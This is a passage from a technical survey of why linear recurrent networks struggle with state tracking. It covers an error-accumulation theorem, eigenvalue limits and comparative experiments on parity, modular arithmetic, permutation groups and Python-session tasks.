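3. A matrix that leaves some vectors unchanged also leaves their sums and multiples unchanged. So A acts as the identity on the whole space that these differences span, which contains every direction leading from one state's vector to another's.
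4. Now add an error δ from this space to the network's state. Then F(c(g) + δ) = F(c(g)) + Aδ = c(g) + δ, so the error is the same after the sequence as before it.

A can still shrink errors in other directions, but those don't lead from one state to another.

The theorem also restricts the eigenvalues a network can use to track a group. If m repetitions of an input x restore every state, then A(x)ᵐ is the identity on the directions that separate states. Every eigenvalue of A(x) on these directions therefore satisfies λᵐ = 1 and has absolute value 1. Shakerinava and colleagues reached a similar condition for diagonal networks by padding the input with extra swaps. The theorem gives the condition for any transition matrix, as long as each state is represented by only one vector.

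A nonlinear update can avoid the theorem's limit because its slope varies from place to place. For example, a nonlinear parity tracker could apply h → tanh(2h) when it reads a zero and h → tanh(−2h) when it reads a one. Its two states are about 0.957 and −0.957. The slope there is about 0.17 in absolute value, so a state that has slipped from 0.957 to 0.857 is 0.02 off after one step and 0.004 off after two. Halfway between the two states, the slope is 2 in absolute value, which pushes them apart. An affine map has the same slope everywhere, so if it pulls stray values back towards 0.957, it also pulls 0.957 and −0.957 towards each other.

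### How long an approximate tracker lasts

A trained network's map differs slightly from the exact map F. Let ηⱼ be the error that the network adds, in the directions that separate states, when it goes through the sequence for the j-th time. Since nothing shrinks the earlier errors, they add up:

```
e(t) = e(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁
```

If the new errors have an average of η̄, the total grows roughly as t·η̄. A decoder that picks the nearest state vector can go wrong once the error reaches half the smallest distance M between two of them. Chung and colleagues therefore estimate that tracking fails after about

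```
T ≈ M / (2‖η̄‖)
```

repetitions, with both lengths measured after the network's final linear readout.

For example, suppose that a network counts ones modulo 3 using three equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, but turns its state 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) too far each time it reads a 1. The answer becomes wrong once the state is more than π/3, or about 1.047 radians, ahead of the correct point, because it is then closer to the next one. The state is 1.04 radians ahead after 104 ones, when the answer is still right, and 1.05 radians ahead after 105, when it is wrong. The formula gives 87 steps, because M is about 1.73 and the error grows by 0.01 per step. This is a little early because the formula treats the error as moving straight toward the nearest wrong vector, while the state actually moves around the circle.

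A network with this error would give the right answer on every string of up to 104 symbols. If its training strings have at most 60 symbols, its training accuracy will be perfect and won't reveal the problem. For the network to stay correct over 1,000 ones, the angle must be accurate to about 0.001 radian, and the required accuracy grows in proportion to the length. A nonlinear tracker doesn't need this accuracy because each update pulls it back to the right state if it is close enough.

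The consistency of the errors matters as much as their size. If each step were off by 0.01 radian in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel. The typical total error after t steps would be 0.01√t radian, so it would take about 11,000 steps to reach the boundary.

In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) found consistent drift in trained networks that multiply exact reflections but have to learn the angles between the mirrors. Networks with four reflections per token, trained to count modulo 3 on strings of 32 symbols, had a median accuracy of 0% at the 512th symbol, where guessing would give 33%. Scoring below chance suggests that the states had rotated systematically onto the wrong positions. These networks had no additive input term, although removing that term had been enough to make Howe's networks generalize on several harder groups.

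### Why parity is a weaker test

An exact linear parity tracker can swap the vectors c(even) and c(odd) with the map h → −h + c(even) + c(odd). If the state is off by δ, each 1 in the input flips the sign of the error. The error never shrinks, but the answer stays correct as long as the size of δ is less than half the distance between the two vectors. Chung and colleagues therefore regard parity as a test of whether an uncorrected error stays within this margin.

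Real multipliers also avoid errors in angle. If the parity counter that only multiplies its state uses −0.99 instead of −1, the state still has the right sign, and tracking fails only when the state becomes too small to read. With a complex multiplier, errors in angle add up, and counting modulo k fails once the total exceeds π/k. If the angle is off by 0.01 radian per step, the network would fail after 158 steps for k = 2 and after 53 for k = 6.

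### Accuracy beyond the training length

Chung and colleagues trained their networks on parity, counting modulo 6 and S₃, with inputs drawn at random from the group. Their experiment closely follows that of Shakerinava and colleagues. Training began with sequences of length 2 and moved to longer ones, up to 60, as the network became accurate enough. They then tested each network on 2,000 new sequences at each length from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and recorded the greatest length at which at least 90% of its answers were correct. For each network design, task and depth, they tried 27 combinations of state size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule, with three random seeds each, and reported the best of the 81 runs.

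The linear designs included Mamba, Negative Mamba (a version of Mamba with multipliers between −1 and 1), and Mamba-3, whose complex multipliers rotate the state but always shrink it slightly. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct used β up to 2, and Gated DeltaProduct applied two reflections per token. The token-gated RNN multiplies its state by one full matrix W, then scales each coordinate by a gate computed from the current token. The state-gated RNN is the same except that its gate also depends on the old state, which makes it nonlinear. The tanh RNN, an older design, applies tanh at every step.

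| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
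| State-gated RNN (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Each cell shows the greatest length the network passed with one layer and with two. A dash means the network didn't finish its training sequence, and 60 means it finished but failed at length 100.

The two nonlinear networks passed every test with all three seeds. Most of the linear ones did well on parity, but none got past 400 when counting modulo 6. Mamba-3 did much worse on parity than Negative Mamba, which fits the point about angles, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

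The lengths these models reach don't closely follow their expressivity. A one-layer Negative Mamba can't track S₃ at every length, whatever its weights, yet it reached length 100, well past its training length. Gated DeltaProduct can represent S₃ exactly if its gate reaches 1, but it failed beyond length 400. *M²RNN* reports a similar gap after training on sequences of 128 symbols. Gated DeltaProduct generalized poorly on S₃, while two nonlinear networks were at least 99.5% accurate up to length 512.

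The exact lengths also vary between implementations. AUSSM, a diagonal network with pure rotations, passed at length 940 on counting modulo 6 in Shakerinava and colleagues' experiments but only at length 200 in Chung and colleagues' experiments. The contrast between linear and nonlinear networks is therefore better established than the ranking of the linear ones.

### What happens to an injected error

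To test whether the networks correct errors, Chung and colleagues ran each one-layer network twice on the same S₃ sequence. They added a little random noise to the state at step 20 of one run, then tracked the difference between the two runs' states.

In a linear RNN, how the error changes depends only on the transition matrices. Both runs apply the same matrices and add the same input terms, so their difference is eₜ = A(xₜ)eₜ₋₁. In Mamba, 26% of the error remained at step 60. In Negative Mamba, 47% remained at step 100, and in Gated DeltaProduct the error never fell below 44% of its original size. The same matrices shrink the distance between two correct states at the same rate, so this decay doesn't correct the error. In the nonlinear networks, the error fell to less than 0.005% of its original size, while the states stayed far enough apart for the decoder to distinguish them.

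In the token-gated RNN, by contrast, the error had grown about 400 billion times larger by step 500, or by roughly 6% per step, yet the network still answered at least 90% of the questions correctly because the distances between its states had grown too. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that without an additive term, one can multiply the state by any constant and divide by it later without changing the result. In such a network, only the size of an error relative to the distance between states matters. The token-gated RNN does have an additive term, but its size is fixed, so it has less effect as the state grows.

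The same recursion describes rounding errors in large language models. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) stored the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B, which combines Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, in fewer bits after every token. Each step multiplied the old rounding error by the transition matrix and added a new one. Parts of the state with longer memory tended to accumulate larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 across 2,304 attention heads. With plain 6-bit rounding, the model's average score on seven reasoning and coding benchmarks fell from 80.6% to 45.0%. Giving more bits to the parts with large, long-lived errors and using better-fitted rounding scales brought the score back to 80.6%. The results show that accumulated error in a linear state can badly damage a working model, although these benchmarks don't isolate state tracking.

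### Spread and separation

Since absolute error can mislead, Chung and colleagues also measured it relative to the distance between states. They ran each network on 200 random S₃ sequences and grouped its internal states at every step by the correct answer. They then computed

```
q(t) = R(t) / M(t)
```

where R(t) is the average distance of a state from the center of its group, and M(t) is the smallest distance between two centers. Both are measured after the final linear readout. If q is below ½, a state at the average distance from its own center is closer to it than to any other.

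In the two nonlinear networks, q stayed below ½ throughout the run. In Mamba and Mamba-3, which hadn't learned the task with one layer, it was above ½ from the start. In Negative Mamba, Gated DeltaProduct and the token-gated RNN, it started below ½ and rose above it before their accuracy failed. At first, most of the spread in Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN was in directions that don't separate the states. By the time they failed, more of it was in the directions that do, and by the theorem, an exact linear tracker can't remove spread in those directions.

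Across 107 runs on S₃, the step at which q crossed ½ correlated at 0.87 with the greatest length the network passed, both on a logarithmic scale. The networks typically failed somewhat after this crossing, when q was about 0.97 and the groups were about as wide as the gaps between them. Any threshold from 0.5 to 4 gives a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90.

However, this correlation comes from measuring the spread while the network was running, not from a forecast based on the weights, because Chung and colleagues couldn't compute the average drift η̄ of a trained network. Some correlation was to be expected, since groups that are as wide as the gaps between them are hard to tell apart almost by definition. The measurement still helps distinguish two ways of failing. If all the states drifted together, the groups could stay narrow while moving away from where the decoder expects them. In the modulo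 3 example, this would happen if every test string contained only ones. q wouldn't rise in that case, because it uses the current centers of the groups. The measured rise in q suggests that on random inputs the groups usually blur into each other instead.

Not every nonlinear operation prevents this. Chung and colleagues replaced tanh with several alternatives in an otherwise identical network tested on S₃. Networks with operations that act on single coordinates or pairs, such as ReLU or taking the larger of two numbers, all reached 1,000. Networks with either of two operations that rescale the whole state vector failed to learn the task. On a circle, for example, rescaling would correct an error in the radius but leave an error in the angle. However, all these networks used the same recurrent matrix for every token, so the ones with rescaling may also have lacked the expressivity to track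 S₃.

### Limits, and linear networks that keep track

The theorem assumes exact tracking with one vector per state. Chung and colleagues extend it to networks that use several vectors for the same state. If the sequence maps each state's set of vectors onto itself, it also maps the set's average to itself, because the map is affine. The same proof then applies to the averages, unless two states have the same average. In that case, if there are finitely many vectors and the sequence only permutes them, repeating it enough times returns each vector to itself, and the original proof applies to the repeated sequence.

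The theorem also doesn't cover resets. A command that multiplies the old state by zero erases its errors too, so errors have little time to build up when resets are frequent. The experiments cover only reversible changes in small groups. Two more groups, with 8 and 12 elements, showed the same contrast, but Chung and colleagues leave tasks closer to language, such as tracking code execution, for later work.

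A network with more than one layer is not affine in its combined state, because nonlinear operations connect the layers. The second layer can erase its own errors by copying clean information from the first, but it can't correct errors in information that only it stores, because its update is still affine for any given output of the first layer.

The longest success on S₃ by a linear network came from the best seed of a two-layer token-gated RNN, which passed at length 1,000. The three seeds with those settings averaged 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The best result shows that a linear network can stay accurate for more than 16 times its training length, even when order matters. It doesn't show that the errors had stopped growing, because Chung and colleagues didn't test longer sequences. The theorem doesn't set a time limit. How long a tracker stays accurate depends on how exact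 its transitions are, and a tracker that makes no errors doesn't need to correct them.

Some linear networks seem to come close to this. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) reports perfect length generalization on a set of regular languages for a one-layer network that mixes several dense matrices in proportions set by the input. Howe's networks without an additive term had a median accuracy of 100% on S₅ at the 512th symbol, 16 times their training length. Howe does not settle why they learned an exact solution for S₅ but drifted when counting modulo 3.

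A linear tracker that computes with whole numbers can avoid arithmetic errors altogether, as the one-layer S₅ tracker described earlier does. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) gives a similar construction whose values all fit into 8-bit integers. As the theorem implies, such a tracker still couldn't repair a stored number changed by a hardware fault.

A network can have exact values built into part of its design and still be inexact after training. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, PD-SSM, whose transitions move each coordinate to exactly one position, passed the S₃ task only up to length 100. This may be because the model also multiplies each coordinate by a complex number that has to be learned accurately.

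## What controlled experiments on synthetic tasks show

Grazzi and colleagues directly tested whether an eigenvalue limit stops a network from tracking state by training Mamba and DeltaNet with eigenvalues limited to [0,1] and with the range extended to [-1,1]. In DeltaNet, extending the range only doubles β, so both versions have the same number of parameters and take the same amount of computation. Neither network learned parity with the narrower range, but both solved it with the wider one.

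### Parity and arithmetic modulo 5

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks with two or three layers on random strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Besides parity, they used arithmetic modulo 5, with and without nested brackets. In the task without brackets, the answer to 2 − 3 − 3 × 2 is 3, because −7 is 3 modulo 5. A network has to store both the sum so far and the unfinished product, since another factor may follow. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so the theorems about regular languages don't cover the task with brackets.

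The table gives scaled accuracy, where 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes. Each cell shows the best of three runs, then the median.

| Network | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba [0,1] | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.095 / 0.066 | 0.123 / 0.116 |
| Mamba [-1,1] | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.241 / 0.214 | 0.116 / 0.098 |
| DeltaNet [0,1] | 0.017 / 0.010 | 0.314 / 0.214 | 0.194 / 0.162 |
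| DeltaNet [-1,1] | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.971 / 0.826 | 0.260 / 0.227 |
| Transformer | 0.022 / 0.003 | 0.031 / 0.018 | 0.067 / 0.064 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.787 / 0.124 | 0.178 / 0.163 |

The parity results match the theory. On arithmetic without brackets, the structure of the matrix matters as well as its eigenvalue range. Negative eigenvalues helped Mamba only a little, which is plausible because a network with real diagonal transitions can't count modulo 5 at any depth. DeltaNet's best score rose from 0.314 to 0.971, but its median was lower, so success depended partly on the random seed. The scores of sLSTM, a nonlinear relative of the LSTM, varied much more. Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce the perfect score its developers had reported on this task.

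The wider eigenvalue range helped little on arithmetic with brackets. In an early version of the DeltaProduct paper, Siems and colleagues found that using two to four Householder factors per token improved on DeltaNet, most clearly on this task. The transformer was nearly perfect up to the training length but fell to chance on longer sequences.

### Permutations of five items

For S₅, Grazzi and colleagues gave their networks a sequence of permutations and trained them to output the combined permutation after each one. The training sequences had 32 tokens, and the test sequences had up to 500. One DeltaNet layer can apply one reflection per token, which is enough for a swap, but some permutations of five items take four. They therefore also tested three easier versions of the task:

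| Inputs | Distinct inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| swaps or no change | 11 | One layer of DeltaNet [-1,1] solved the task. Five layers of DeltaNet [0,1] got only slightly past the training length. |
| permutations of up to three items | 31 | All networks did much worse, but five layers of DeltaNet [-1,1] still generalized well. |
| any permutation, with four tokens for each | 121 | Five layers of DeltaNet [-1,1] worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. |
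| any permutation | 120 | Every network failed before length 30. |

In the version with four tokens, three identical filler tokens follow each permutation, and the network must give its answer at the last one. The fillers give the network time to apply more reflections. In a one-layer network they would all trigger the same transition, so earlier layers have to pass on which permutation is being processed. The training sequences had 64 tokens, or 16 permutations, and the best network worked on sequences about three times as long, although one of its three runs failed.

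Mamba did poorly on all four versions with either range. It did better than the other networks on addition modulo 60, even though its real diagonal transitions can't solve that task for sequences of arbitrary length. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that the networks learned shortcuts, because none of them generalized well to longer sequences. They ran this test with only one seed.

Grazzi and colleagues also trained a one-layer network that learns a separate 32 × 32 matrix for every input, with no limit on its norm. This network can easily express S₅, but in some of the tests its accuracy fell quickly beyond a certain sequence length. They think the norms of the learned matrices were not close enough to 1. The decoder scaled the state back to a norm of at most 1 before reading it, but this can't correct for some directions having grown faster than others. This is one of the few tests in which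 state tracking seems to have failed because there was no norm limit, rather than because of one.

### How many reflections a token needs

DeltaProduct makes it possible to vary the number of reflections per token directly. Siems and colleagues trained it on sequences of 128 permutations and tested it on up to 512. They varied either the number of Householder factors in a single layer or the number of layers with one factor each:

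| Group | Elements | Factors needed in one layer | Layers needed with one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| S₄ | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| A₅ | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| S₅ | 120 | 4 | more than 10 |

The third column shows what a network needed to work reliably beyond the training length. The fourth shows what it needed to fit sequences of the training length, which is an easier standard. Even by that standard, adding layers was less effective than adding factors, and it made length generalization worse.

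The numbers of factors match the theory. S₄ and A₅ needed only two because a network can treat their permutations as rotations in three dimensions. Siems and colleagues checked whether a trained network really represented S₄ as the rotations of a cube. In one of its heads, which are parts of a layer with their own state, both β values were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, so both factors were nearly exact reflections. The keys, which set the directions of these reflections, lay almost entirely in three dimensions, with three principal components explaining more than 95% of their variance. These measurements are good evidence that the network learned the cube's rotations without being given them.

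When Siems and colleagues limited the eigenvalues to [0,1], DeltaProduct failed on every group even at the training length, regardless of the number of factors. The theorems concern unlimited lengths, so they don't require failure at the training length. With β at most 1, the factors can't rearrange the state without shrinking part of it, and this shrinking seems to matter well before 128 steps.

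The results with one factor are harder to explain. Two layers are enough for S₃ in theory, but the trained networks needed three. A₅ needed half as many layers as S₄, even though S₄ is solvable and A₅ is not. We therefore can't predict from a group's place in the theory how deep a trained network must be.

### Sparse transitions

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* compares many matrix structures on parity, arithmetic modulo 5 and cycle navigation, in which a walker moves back and forth on a ring of five places. The two-layer networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols. The table shows their average percent accuracy over five runs on strings of 40 to 256 symbols. The result for Flash PD-SSM comes from Carzaniga and colleagues, who used the same setup.

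| Network | Cycle navigation | Arithmetic modulo 5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 50.7 | 38.1 | 54.5 |
| Complex diagonal | 90.4 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| DeltaNet [-1,1] | 47.3 | 63.9 | 97.2 |
| RWKV-7 | 37.8 | 41.6 | 51.0 |
| Gated DeltaProduct [-1,1] | 61.4 | 58.0 | 98.8 |
| Full matrices in blocks of four | 100.0 | 45.6 | 88.4 |
| Full matrix at every 16th token | 77.3 | 94.5 | 81.0 |
| PD-SSM | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
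| Flash PD-SSM | 92.7 | 94.7 | 99.0 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

PD-SSM was the only design to exceed 95% on all three tasks. It can represent permutations without learning an exact angle or a β of exactly 2, because each column of P always contains a single 1. RWKV-7 scored close to chance on parity, even though it is expressive in theory. This may be because its usual version allows negative eigenvalues only down to about −0.45, which would make a parity counter fade within a few steps.

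The paper also tests A₅ and S₅ with different numbers of distinct permutations in the input. Two permutations are enough to generate either group. The tests again used strings of up to 40 symbols for training and up to 256 for evaluation, and the table gives the best of three runs:

| Network | A₅, 2 permutations | A₅, 12 | S₅, 4 | S₅, 8 | S₅, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex diagonal, two layers | 15.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
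| Gated DeltaProduct, one layer, four factors | 97.9% | 60.5% | 88.7% | 57.4% | 1.23% |
| PD-SSM, one layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.07% |

With 32 permutations, both networks scored close to the 0.83% expected from guessing. Expressivity doesn't explain this, because PD-SSM had 128 coordinates for the 120 states of S₅ and 32 trainable matrices for the 32 permutations, which is enough for an exact solution. Four Householder factors are also enough for S₅, and Siems and colleagues successfully trained DeltaProduct with four factors on the full group. Their network had no gate, and they trained it on longer sequences with an answer after every permutation, so any of these differences might matter.

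Another test replaced the symbols with English sentences about taking a bus or going for a run, which described moves through a network of places. Each move could appear in several wordings of different lengths. The experimenters froze Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a pretrained transformer, replaced its last layer with a single trainable recurrent layer, and trained that layer on up to 25 sentences at a time. PD-SSM learned both parity and A₅ and worked on longer sequences. A complex diagonal layer didn't learn even the simpler task, parity, although it can express it. The transformer was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the recurrent layer, but most of the language processing took place in the transformer.

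### Pure rotations

The complex diagonal network scored poorly on parity even though, like Mamba [-1,1], it can use multipliers close to −1. This may be because its multipliers always shrink the state slightly. AUSSM's complex multipliers have an absolute value of exactly 1. Karuvally and colleagues report that it reached a scaled accuracy of 1.0 on both parity and cycle navigation, again with training up to length 40 and tests up to 256, while a complex version of Mamba reached only 0.27 on parity and 0.42 on cycle navigation. The networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that complex eigenvalues help more when the design keeps their magnitude at 1.

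The same property seems to hurt on other tasks:

| Task | Mamba | Mamba [-1,1] | AUSSM | AUSSM with Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cycle navigation | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic without brackets | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Finding the most common symbol | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Counting the most common symbol | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
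| Repeating a sequence | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Karuvally and colleagues suggest that tasks such as finding the most common symbol may need a state that can decay. Adding Mamba layers restored most of the lost accuracy on the counting task and more than doubled the score on repetition. On arithmetic, the combined model reached only about half of the possible score. It can in theory recognize the regular language that defines this task, so the shortfall again comes from training.

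### Tracking variables in Python sessions

Most of the group experiments give the network the right answer after every input. A language model instead learns to predict the next token, and ordinary text rarely states everything that has changed. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* therefore turns the S₅ task into transcripts of Python sessions. Commands rearrange the values of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. If they revealed all of it, a model could ignore everything before the most recent print statement.

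In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on sessions with 64 commands. It could follow swaps when print statements were frequent, but its accuracy fell as they became rarer. With arbitrary permutations, it failed as soon as there were gaps between print statements.

They then trained three models with 280 million parameters each from scratch: a transformer, DeltaNet [0,1] and DeltaNet [-1,1]. The training sessions had 8 to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one to eight of them. In tests with 128 commands and a print statement after every 16, only DeltaNet [-1,1] reliably gave the right values, and it did so with all five seeds. Each command is many tokens long, so the network can apply several reflections per command, as it could with the filler tokens.

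One experiment tested how the trained DeltaNet tracked the variables. One head in layer 12 set β close to 2 for most tokens, and its keys lay in far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. Gradually reducing this head's range of β until its eigenvalues lay in [0,1] sharply lowered accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect on accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the measurements on S₄ because it shows that the trained model's accuracy depends on the negative eigenvalues of one particular head.

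### When the changes are uncertain

A reader of real code often can't know the program's state, because the program may branch on a random number or on the reply of an outside service. The reader then has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The paper on Python sessions argues that linear RNNs have trouble with such beliefs even if their eigenvalues are unrestricted.

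Suppose that a job has either crashed (state 1) or is running in one of two modes (states 2 and 3). At each step, a running job crashes with probability ½. The program then prints that the job is still running, which rules out state 1. To update the belief, one sets the probability of state 1 to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. An affine update can do everything except the rescaling, because that requires dividing by a sum that depends on the state. A linear network could leave the rescaling to its decoder, but its stored numbers would then keep shrinking:

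| Event | Correct belief | Linear state |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |
| possible crash | ½, ¼, ¼ | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| "still running" | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| possible crash | ½, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ⅛, ⅛ |
| "still running" | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ⅛, ⅛ |

The proportions in the linear state are always right, so the decoder can recover the belief as long as the numbers are large enough to store. The numbers halve every round and become zero after about 150 rounds in float32, or after 24 in float16.

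A linear layer can't always cancel the shrinkage by rescaling its state, because the right factor depends on the current belief and the layer's multiplier can depend only on its input. Doubling the state at each "still running" would work in this example, but if the program printed the message twice in a row, the second message would rule out nothing, and doubling again would make the state grow. Doubling would also break a norm limit of 1. The additive term can't restore the right proportions either, because it too depends only on the input.

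For permutations, a full belief needs one number for each arrangement, which is 120 for five variables and about 3.6 million for ten. A smaller representation stores only the probability of each value being in each position, which takes 25 or 100 numbers. When a print statement reveals a variable's value, the additive term can reset the matching cell of this table to 1. The table stays usable if the program prints every variable from time to time. But suppose the program repeatedly swaps the second and third variables with probability ½ and then prints only the second, which always turns out to have its original value. The third must then have its original value too, but the stored probability of this halves each time, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and approaches zero.

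This argument covers only two natural ways of storing a belief. Finite precision allows only finitely many beliefs, so a linear network could in principle represent each one as a state of an automaton, but with ten variables and ten levels per probability, the automaton would need about 10⁸¹ states. The difficulty also disappears if the program often prints the whole state, since the network can then erase its old belief and start again. The paper tests trained models only on sessions where every change is visible, so it is still unknown how often uncertainty causes failures on real code.

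### How much depends on the setup

Changing only the eigenvalue range isolates its effect well, and reducing β in a single head does so within one trained model. Comparisons between different designs are less reliable because the same network can score very differently from one paper to the next. On cycle navigation, plain Mamba has a scaled accuracy of 0.86 in Karuvally and colleagues' table, which takes the figure from earlier work. Its 50.7% in the comparison of matrix structures corresponds to a scaled accuracy of 0.38, although the training and test lengths are the same. Gated DeltaProduct's five-run average on arithmetic modulo 5 is 58.0% in that comparison and 78.4% in Carzaniga and colleagues' table.

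Reporting the best run also makes a design look more dependable than it is. DeltaNet [-1,1] reached 0.971 on arithmetic without brackets in its best run, but Carzaniga and colleagues report an average of 66.4%, or 0.58 on the scaled measure. The experimenters usually also tried several learning rates. In the PD-SSM experiments, each run's score is its best result on the long strings at any point in training, which hides any later decline. Someone who trains a language model once can't choose among runs.

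The format of a task can matter as much as the eigenvalue range. DeltaNet [-1,1] failed on S₅ when each permutation was a single token, but three filler tokens made the task learnable. In the Python sessions, whether the pretrained transformer could follow swaps depended on the number of print statements. These tasks also use few symbols, from two in parity to 121 in the S₅ experiments, and nearly every symbol changes the state according to a fixed rule. A language model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any particular variable, so the model must also learn which ones to ignore.

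## Why training misses solutions that the model can express

A two-layer complex diagonal network can track S₃ at any length by using one layer to count modulo 2 and the other to count modulo 3. When Shakerinava and colleagues trained such networks, none of them passed an S₃ test beyond the training length. Since the network can express a solution, training must have failed to find it. Researchers have blamed failures beyond the training length on the additive input term, on hidden states that never occur in training, and on large learning rates. Each explanation has some experimental support, mostly from small networks.

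### Diagonal networks on S₃

Shakerinava and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols, in almost the same setup that Chung and colleagues used later. Each cell in the table gives the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which the best run was more than 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the network failed at length 100. The simplified AUSSM has no additive term and uses a simpler formula for its rotation angles.

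| Task | Negative Mamba | AUSSM | Simplified AUSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 200 | 160 / 1,000 |
| Counting modulo 6 | – / – | 940 / 100 | 240 / 240 |
| Counting modulo 24 | – / – | 260 / 160 | 240 / 300 |
| Counting modulo 60 | – / – | 240 / – | 300 / 260 |
| Two counters, modulo 2 and 4 | – / 360 | 200 / – | 140 / 160 |
| Two counters, modulo 3 and 6 | – / – | 200 / 200 | 500 / 260 |
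| S₃ | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| A₄ | – / – | – / – | – / – |

In theory, a two-layer AUSSM can express every task in the table. The training data were sufficient for learning S₃ and A₄, since an ordinary one-layer nonlinear RNN passed both at length 1,000. That RNN failed on A₅ and on counting modulo 60, although it can express both, so a failed run alone is weak evidence that a model cannot express a task.

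A second layer turned failure into success in only one case. Negative Mamba can count modulo 4 with two layers, and with two it passed the test with counters modulo 2 and 4, which it failed with one. A second layer also helped the simplified AUSSM stay accurate on longer sequences in three tasks, but made it worse on two others. It made the full AUSSM worse on five of the six commutative tasks, although an extra layer can only add to what a network can express. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* reports a similar pattern for another complex diagonal network. On a commutative group with 60 elements, that network's best accuracy on sequences of up to 600 symbols was 81.7% with one layer and 24.6% with two, even though both versions fitted the training lengths perfectly. The one-layer average over three seeds was only 35.4%, so the 81.7% owes much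 to a lucky seed.

Training may be difficult partly because the two layers depend on each other. For S₃, the second layer has to rotate forwards or backwards depending on the first layer's count, so it can't learn the right rule until the first layer is nearly correct. To test whether training could keep a solution once it was close to one, Shakerinava and colleagues started AUSSM near the exact weights for S₃. When the starting weights were close enough, the network learned the task and stayed accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Training therefore seems to reach the solution from nearby weights, but it doesn't get close enough when it starts from random ones.

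### Removing the additive term

Howe compared a one-layer network with and without its additive input term. For each token, the network multiplies its state by a fixed number of exact reflections, whose directions depend on the token. The reflections alone can express every task in the experiment, so removing the additive term changes only which solutions training is likely to find.

Each task has two input symbols, and after each symbol the network must output the current position of one particular item. For S₅, the symbols are a swap of two items and a cycle of all five. Tracking one item is easier than identifying which of the 120 arrangements has been reached, since the item has only five possible positions, but the order of the inputs still matters. The training sequences had 32 symbols. The table gives the median accuracy over five seeds at the 512th symbol. At the 32nd symbol, every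 network in the table had a median accuracy of 100%.

| Task | Reflections per token | With the additive term | Without it | Term set to zero after training | Runs above 90% after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 2 of 5 |
| S₄ | 3 | 26% | 100% | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| A₅ | 4 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| S₅ | 4 | 20% | 100% | 99% | 5 of 5 |

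With the additive term, accuracy at the 512th symbol was close to chance on every task. Without it, the networks were almost always right on every task except counting modulo 3.

With fewer reflections than the table shows, the networks for S₄, A₅ and S₅ could not even fit the training sequences. Siems and colleagues needed only two reflections for S₄ and A₅, but they used a different output format, which let the network represent the four items that S₄ permutes as the diagonals of a cube. A diagonal has no front or back, so a vector v and its opposite −v stand for the same item. Howe used a linear readout, which gives v and −v opposite scores, so they can't stand for the same item.

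In a second experiment, Howe built exact solutions for parity and S₅ by hand, set the additive term to zero, and trained the networks as before. In the networks that could change the additive term, its typical length on S₅ grew from 0 to 0.77, and accuracy at the 512th symbol fell from 100% to 23%. The networks without the term stayed at 100%. Howe cites Shakerinava and colleagues as finding that the learning problem persists even near a solution, but they report that starting near one helped. Their experiment differs from Howe's in the kind of network and the test length, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

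### What the additive term does to the state

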